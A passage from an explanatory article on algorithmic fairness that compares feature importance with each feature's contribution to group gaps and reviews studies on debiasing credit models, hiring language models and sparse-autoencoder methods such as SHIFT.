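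Housing law is more settled because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Fortune (2024) reports that SafeRent Solutions, which scores prospective tenants, agreed to pay more than $2.2 million and withdraw parts of its products to settle a discrimination suit. SafeRent admitted no fault, so the settlement doesn't establish that its scores were discriminatory.

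Federal examiners may now see refusal letters more often than comparisons between groups, so they could be more tempted to treat the letters as evidence that a lender is fair.

### How people respond to explanations

Experiments suggest that people make similar errors when they see which features influenced a prediction. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2024) compared models biased through a protected feature with models biased through a proxy. Explanations helped participants notice bias through the protected feature but not bias through the proxy. They also tended to make participants agree more with biased predictions of either kind. When the bias came through a proxy, telling participants about the bias or about the proxy's correlation with the protected feature helped them recognise the unfairness and make fairer decisions.

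Goyal and colleagues' result supports the concern about DUO-like cases. Sex or race in a list of features is an obvious warning, but distance and education are not, unless someone also explains how they relate to the groups.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography and an AI recommendation. Some explanations highlighted words related to gender, while others highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job. Participants who saw the gendered words were more likely to override recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, while those who saw the job-related words relied on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotyped errors.

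Neither kind of explanation helped people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Participants were judging whether the highlighted words looked appropriate, not whether the AI treated men and women equally. An importance chart full of reasonable-looking features could reassure an auditor in the same way.

A possible remedy is to show people each feature's contribution to unfairness instead. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 non-experts in the United States, who read profiles based on COMPAS records and decided whether to grant parole. Daish and colleagues balanced the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history and reoffending.

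Each participant made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with both advice and a bias chart. The chart showed the AI's total ethnic bias as a line and each feature's contribution to it as a bar. Daish and colleagues describe how to calculate such bars by shuffling, but the charts in the experiment used random numbers. The advice was also simulated and was right exactly half the time.

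For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between decisions about men and women, and between decisions about Black and white candidates. The averages, in percentage points, fell at each step:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
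| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the different numbers of decisions could explain the whole improvement. They counted every gap as positive, whichever group it favoured. Someone who judges four men and four women, with a 60% chance of being right about each, will usually do better on one sex by luck. The bottom row gives the average size of these accidental gaps, which shrink as people make more decisions. In all three conditions, the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

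Daish and colleagues say they simulated the design in advance and found no significant effect of the extra variability. But two other results fit the chance explanation. The gap by sex fell about as much as the gap by race, although the charts concerned only ethnic bias. Both gaps also fell when participants received advice without a chart.

The study reports one improvement in performance. The average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the chart, but overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Half the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time must have been right in more than half of their denials overall. The 45% figure is probably lower because it averages each participant's percentage, and some participants, with only eight decisions to make, denied parole just a few times.

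The average usability score fell from 75.8 when participants worked alone to 65.2 when they had the chart, and they identified the direction of the displayed bias correctly only 60% of the time. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and use charts from a real model. It would also include an ordinary importance chart, since this study cannot show whether a contribution chart works better than an importance chart.

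### What importance charts are good for

Auditors have strong practical reasons to use importance charts. The charts are easy to produce and don't require protected data, which an auditor may not have or may wait a long time to get. EU law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, and DUO had to ask the national statistics office for totals by migration background.

Feature importance can also help an auditor decide where to look. DUO's auditors would have been right to start with distance. When a model has hundreds of features, an auditor can also use very short SHAP bars to rule out large individual contributions to the gap in mean scores.

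There are other ways to look for problems without protected data. Holstege and colleagues used a program that divides people into clusters with similar features and searches for clusters with unusual outcomes. For 2014, it divided the 214,599 students with a known distance into three:

| Cluster | Students with high-risk scores | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
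| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 50% | 41% |

The program found these clusters without using migration background. But clusters with different rates of high-risk scores were almost certain to appear, because the program grouped students by the same three features that determined the score. Holstege and colleagues needed totals from the statistics office to learn that the third cluster contained so many students with a non-European background. They present the program as a starting point for human experts, not as a test for discrimination.

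Importance also matters after an auditor finds a gap, because a firm that wants to justify using a feature usually has to show that the feature helps predict something relevant. A SHAP chart can't show this, because it measures only how much the model relies on the feature. To find out whether type of education helped identify misuse, DUO had to compare it with the results of checks on randomly chosen students.

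## Choosing features for a fairer model

A developer who wants to narrow a group gap needs to know both each feature's importance and its contribution to the gap to decide which features to keep, change or remove.

### What the two scores recommend

| | Widens the gap | Doesn't widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Important | Ask what justifies its effect, and look for a substitute | Keep it |
| Unimportant | Try removing it | Leave it alone |

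The table below illustrates this with the lender that has five features and a 17-point gap in mean scores. The last two columns give the result of removing each feature and retraining by least squares. "Predictive power" is how much lower the full model's squared loss is than that of a model that gives everyone the average score.

| Feature removed | Importance | Contribution | Gap after retraining | Predictive power lost |
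|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 31.9 | 0 | 17.0 | 62% |
| Income | 19.9 | +5.0 | 14.0 | 24% |
| Years in job | 9.6 | −3.6 | 19.2 | 6% |
| Length of credit file | 8.0 | +6.0 | 13.2 | 4% |
| Postcode | 6.5 | +9.6 | 8.5 | 2% |

Postcode is the best candidate for removal. Removing it halves the gap and loses little predictive power, while removing income loses ten times as much and narrows the gap by only 3 points.

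Removing an unimportant feature that widens the gap between groups doesn't help much if other features can take its place, as house prices did for postcode. Removing it can also hurt the few people for whom it matters a great deal.

A developer can safely leave the other unimportant features alone only after also checking their combined contribution, because small contributions can add up, as those of the 30 spending features did. Leaving a feature alone means keeping it in the model. Removing years in job to simplify the model, for example, would widen the gap by about 2 points.

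An important feature that doesn't widen the gap between groups can still be a bad choice if the label is faulty, as in the health model trained to predict medical costs. A feature can also have a large SHAP value but no predictive value.

Important features that widen the gap are the hardest to deal with. Some have a good justification, like lifting ability for a moving company, and some don't, like the aptitude test that gave every man an extra point. Sometimes a more direct measure can replace the feature. A lender that uses the default rate at an applicant's college to estimate the applicant's finances could use the applicant's own income and debts instead.

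### From scores to a new model

The scores only suggest changes, which the developer then has to test:

1. Choose the group gap and check the label.
2. Calculate both scores for each feature and for sets of correlated features. A permutation or leave-one-out test is better than SHAP for importance here, because the developer needs to know how much accuracy is at stake.
3. List possible changes. Besides removing a feature, a developer can replace it, record it in less detail or add a missing one. In the earlier example where a short credit file predicted poor payment, adding payment history to a model that lacked it would have narrowed the gap by 8 points.
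4. Retrain a model for each change, repeating the whole training procedure.
5. Compare accuracy and the gap at the cutoff the lender will really use, and choose a model.
6. Measure both again on people whose records played no part in the training or the choice.

Step 6 matters because the change that performs best in a comparison usually does so partly by luck. With 1,000 applicants from each group and approval rates of 60% and 45%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A developer who tries 20 changes and reports the best result from the same data will probably overstate the improvement.

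### Methods that select on both criteria

Choosing features for both accuracy and fairness goes back at least to *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača et al., 2018). The researchers based their fairness score on a survey that asked people whether it was fair to use each feature, including when it would increase accuracy or widen a disparity. They then looked for accurate sets of features that most people accepted.

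Later methods replace the survey with a calculation. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) includes a simple one as a baseline. This baseline ranks features by how well they predict the label, with a penalty for how well they predict the protected attribute. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the size of the penalty, and the model uses the top-ranked features.

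The weakness of this method is that it penalises features for their association with the group instead of their contribution to the gap. For the lender, groups A and B differ by 0.3 standard deviations on years in job and by 0.2 on income. Years in job would therefore get the larger penalty, even though it narrows the gap and income widens it.

Khodadadian and colleagues give each feature an accuracy score and a discrimination score in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021). They first define both scores for sets of features, to account for overlapping information, and then use the Shapley formula to calculate the scores for each feature. The scores depend only on the data, so a developer can calculate them before training a model. For the same reason, the scores describe what a model could do with a feature, which may differ from what the finished model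 does with it.

Causal methods use statistical tests to choose which features a model can safely use. SeqSel, from Galhotra and colleagues, starts with features that experts have approved and adds others only if the tests suggest that they won't make the predictions less fair. This caution can reduce accuracy, as *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) and *Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) both report. Both papers also report that their own methods are fairer than the alternatives, with comparable accuracy, on most data sets. Both comparisons come from developers of competing methods, so an independent test would be more convincing.

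The accuracy loss comes mainly from removing features that carry information about both the label and the protected attribute. *Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (2024) presents a method that removes these features and adds others that overlap with them to recover some of the accuracy. Some of the replacements also carry information about the protected attribute. The paper describes the resulting loss of fairness as acceptable, but a developer should measure it, because a replacement can bring back the gap between groups that the removal closed.

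### Changing values instead of removing columns

Zhu, Bian and You (2025), in *FairSHAP*, keep every column and alter a few of the values in the training data. Their target is "discriminative risk", which is how much the model's prediction for a person changes when only the protected attribute changes. For groups defined by sex, the method works as follows:

1. Match each man in the training data with the most similar woman, and each woman with the most similar man.
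2. Use the Shapley formula to divide each person's discriminative risk among that person's features.
3. Wherever a feature's share is at least 0.05, replace its value with the match's value.
4. Retrain the model on the altered data.

The method changed at most 1.6% of the training values, and accuracy never fell by more than a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Disparate Impact Remover, an older method that makes each feature's distribution more alike across groups. The statistical parity gaps, in percentage points, were:

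| Data set and groups | Original model | FairSHAP | Disparate Impact Remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, by sex | 5.1 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| COMPAS, by sex | 15.5 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| COMPAS, by race | 19.7 | 18.6 | 16.6 |
| Adult, by sex | 18.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
| Default Credit, by sex | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

FairSHAP narrowed every gap, but most improvements were small. On COMPAS by race, the 1.1-point fall is smaller than the standard deviation across the five test samples, and the older method did better. A version that altered randomly chosen values of matched people, without using Shapley values, had a gap of 18.4 there. On Adult, the Shapley step seems to have helped, because the random version left the gap at 18.2.

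A bigger limitation is that FairSHAP targets discriminative risk, which is zero for everyone if the model has no column for the protected attribute. FairSHAP would then change nothing, however large the group gap was. Another method in the comparison reduced the risk on Adult to zero but still left a parity gap of 18.2 points. FairSHAP in this form would therefore not help US lenders, who keep race and sex out of their credit models.

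The 2025 version also contains a theorem that replacing a feature's value lowers the person's risk by exactly that feature's share. The theorem fails when features interact. Suppose a model takes an applicant's sex into account if either of two features has a certain value, and for one applicant both do. Each feature gets half of the risk, but replacing only one leaves the risk unchanged. The abstract of the version accepted for AISTATS 2026, also titled *FairSHAP*, limits the guarantee by adding a term for interactions.

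### Weak features with too much weight

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, a 2019 paper by Leino and colleagues, studies bias that arises when a model gives too much weight to features that are only moderately predictive. Gradient descent, a common training method, tends to do this when training data are scarce. The paper's feature-selection methods, which remove features from the model, consistently reduced this bias without harming accuracy. In some cases they eliminated it and made the model slightly more accurate.

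"Bias" in that paper means that a model predicts one class more often than it should. If 60% of applicants repay and a model predicts that 70% will, it is biased in this sense even if all the applicants belong to one group.

The same flaw could still widen a group gap. The lender's 30 spending features add 15 points to the gap when each has a weight of 1. If scarce data pushed every weight up to 1.5, the features would add 22.5 points. Correcting the weights would make the model more accurate and narrow the gap. But if the overweighted features favoured group B, the correction would widen the gap, so the developer still needs the contribution scores.

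### Removal and automated search in consumer lending

The most useful evidence on lending comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, and researchers at Stanford. They tested open-source tools and tools from seven technology companies on models trained with US credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017. Some of the models used hundreds of features.

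They first checked whether the tools could find features linked to the disparity between minority applicants and others. For each feature a tool flagged, they reweighted the applicants so that both groups had the same distribution of that feature. This raised the ratio of the groups' approval rates by 17 percentage points on average. Tools that combined a feature's importance with its correlation with the protected attribute usually beat a random choice of features. Tools that ignored importance beat a random choice only 19% of the time. This fits the rule that a proxy normally needs both an association with the protected attribute and influence on the model's output.

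But reweighting also changes everything that correlates with the blamed feature. If a lender's data are reweighted to include fewer minority applicants with past bankruptcies, they will also include fewer with past defaults. When Blattner and colleagues instead changed only the ten blamed features, the approval ratio for the two complex models rarely improved. The blamed features were good markers of other, related differences between the groups, and much of the disparity came through those other differences.

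That helps explain the results when companies proposed fairer models. Two companies recommended dropping the features blamed for the disparity. For the complex model in this test, the best of these proposals reduced the disparity but also made the model much less accurate, and the worst reduced accuracy without helping minority applicants. Dropping features worked better in some simple models, partly because the researchers replaced the dropped features with newly selected ones. One company's own model also improved the approval ratio, but not a measure that compares the groups' average scores.

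The automated methods did much better. They included:

- **Joint optimisation:** training rewards accuracy and penalises the disparity at the same time.
- **Adversarial debiasing:** a second model tries to guess people's group from the first model's predictions, and training makes this harder.
- **Broad search:** software trains models with many combinations of features and settings, and a separate team can then compare their accuracy and fairness.

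In the complex model, these methods typically raised the approval ratio by about 10 percentage points. The cost was about 2.5 points of AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. For one fairly lenient cutoff, the fairest model from each of three methods gave these approval rates:

| | Minority applicants | Other applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
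| Method 1 | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Method 2 | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Method 3 | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

The new models also approved more minority applicants who went on to default, raising that error rate by 7, 8 and 16 points. Part of the third method's gain may come from approving more people, which a lender could do by loosening its cutoff.

The improvements held on fresh data in which minority applicants made up 30% of the total instead of 20%. They also held when the companies had no group data for the new applicants, although achieving the same fairness then lowered AUC by a further 1 to 2 points. No method was best on every measure.

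In a 2022 summary of the study, Blattner and colleagues conclude that knowing which features drive a disparity does not lead to fairer models if developers use the knowledge mechanically. They are right to include "mechanically", because the results don't show that choosing features is useless. The broad search also chose features, but it tried many combinations and measured the outcome of each. The companies that dropped features proposed only a few models, which may explain some of the difference. The data provider also hid many feature names, so the companies couldn't use their knowledge of lending to pick better replacements.

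These results matter legally because a lender defending a disparity may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative did not exist. A lender that dropped two features blamed for the disparity, saw little improvement and stopped would have weak evidence of this.

### Why adjusting every weight costs less

Dropping a feature forces its weight to zero, whereas joint optimisation can change every weight a little. For the lender's weighted sum, it is possible to calculate the cheapest way to cut the gap in mean scores by a given amount. If the features are unrelated within each group, the change in each weight is:

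change in weight = −cut × (d / v) / Σ(d² / v)

Here d is group A's lead on the feature, v is the feature's variance within each group, and the sum covers all the features. The largest changes go to features that separate the groups most sharply. To match the 8.5-point cut from removing postcode, the weights would be:

| | Original | Postcode removed | Cheapest adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 40 | 40 |
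| Income | 25 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
| Years in job | 12 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| Length of credit file | 10 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Postcode | 8 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Gap in mean scores | 17.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Predictive power lost | 0 | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Removing postcode makes the lender rely more on the credit file, which also favours group A, and less on years in job, which favours group B. The adjustment that loses the least accuracy relies less on the credit file and more on years in job, while keeping a little of postcode's predictive information.

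Under this formula, cutting the gap by more than about 12 points would make the weight on postcode negative, and closing the gap completely would take the weight to −3.5. Applicants would then lose points for living where past borrowers had repaid their loans. This resembles the hiring model that favoured long hair to increase the number of women hired. A developer can prevent this by not allowing any weight to change sign during the search, but the model would then lose somewhat more accuracy.

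An automated search also produces many models, and someone has to choose among them. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2025) groups candidate models by their feature importance scores, adjusted so that models with similar accuracy and fairness end up close together. A bank could use the groups to find a model that balances accuracy and fairness acceptably and relies on features the bank can defend. Adding scores for each feature's contribution to group bias would make the comparison more informative.

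### Features inside a neural network

A model that reads text has no columns for income or postcode. Developers can still look for features inside it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into a long list of patterns. Only a few patterns are active at a time, and people can often tell what each one responds to, such as words about women.

Marks and colleagues used these internal features to correct a biased classifier in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their classifier, based on a small language model called Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do well by recognising gender alone. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

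1. Find the internal features that most influence the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person look at each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. Retrain the classifier on the same data, if necessary.

The first step measures each feature's importance, and the second assesses its relevance, which is a separate property. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 influential features irrelevant. Calculating each feature's contribution to a gap between groups could not have replaced their judgement, because gender and profession coincided perfectly in the training data.

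Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy rose from 62% to 88% after they switched off the 55 features, and to 93% after retraining, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data. As a check, they used balanced data to pick the 55 internal features with the most effect on recognising gender. Switching those off gave the same overall accuracy as switching off the features chosen by people, but accuracy for the worst-served group was lower, at 63% rather than 76%.

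Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger models. Each cell gives overall accuracy, followed by accuracy for the worst-served group:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 62% / 24% | 70% / 4% | 71% / 23% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88% / 76% | 73% / 44% | 77% / 68% |
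| SHIFT with retraining | 93% / 89% | 94% / 92% | 96% / 90% |
| Linear probing | 84% / 70% | 90% / 88% | 95% / 91% |

In the larger models, switching off features removed most of the information about gender but also made the classifier worse at recognising professions. Retraining restored that ability without making the classifier rely on gender again, even though gender still predicted profession in the training data. When a lender removes a column from a table of data, retraining often brings the lost information back, because the model learns to use correlated columns instead. SHIFT probably avoids this by removing dozens of related features at once.

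The last row shows a simpler method, which fits a small linear classifier to the internal features. It did about as well as SHIFT on the largest model. Yin and colleagues' own method, which finds influential features by regression, matched SHIFT's accuracy and took about 2 minutes on that model instead of 15, not counting the time people spent interpreting the features.

Other researchers have turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model replaces the human who judges the features. The scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the initial selection of features accounted for much of the result. However, that selection used data on the unwanted attribute, which the original method did not need. *Aligned Training* (2026) still uses a version of the test to compare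 ways of training autoencoders.

A suspicious feature may have no influence on a model, in which case removing it achieves nothing. *UNMASK* (2026) tested this with a classifier of film reviews. Eight suspicious features had passed an initial screening, but a causal check found that the classifier didn't depend on any of them. Eight methods of correcting for these features generally left accuracy on other kinds of text unchanged or lower. One method cut accuracy on the film reviews from 92% to 72%. The experiment used a single training run, but it supports checking a feature's influence before removing it.

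Vision models pose a similar problem when nobody has recorded the groups. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank a model's internal concepts by how they would have to change to correct its mistakes. A concept is a possible source of bias if the model should use it more in the cases it missed and less in its false alarms. The ranking can suggest which concepts to examine, but it doesn't measure a gap between particular groups.

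### Race and gender directions in hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a related idea to language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models pairs of résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different races or genders, and compared how often each version got an interview.

In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept the gaps close to zero. The gaps returned when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

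Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which one model changed its decision when the name changed, and found no mention of race or gender in the model's written reasoning. Removing names from the résumés would not have been enough to eliminate the bias, because the models they tested also favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college.

Their remedy works on the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and used the difference between the averages, after rescaling, as a "race direction". They found a gender direction in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves its activity to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

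new activity = activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked for the college clues, although the directions came from a separate data set without them. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 points or less for two of the four models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the two models with the larger losses.

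Karvonen and Marks chose the directions by their association with race and gender, then confirmed that the directions contributed to the gap by editing them and measuring the gap again. But because the paired résumés are otherwise identical, their test cannot detect a gap that comes from real differences between applicants, such as years of experience. An employer could apply the edit and still interview men and women at very different rates. The edit also requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

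More recent audits show why developers have to keep measuring bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with more than 24,000 paired applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White candidates by 2.1 points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and its 2026 model had no detectable racial gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that most recent models favour women, but that the wording of a job advertisement may change which gender they favour. A correction that added points for Black candidates would have narrowed the gap in the 2023 OpenAI model and widened it in the 2024 one. Moving everyone to the midpoint doesn't require knowing in advance which group a model favours.
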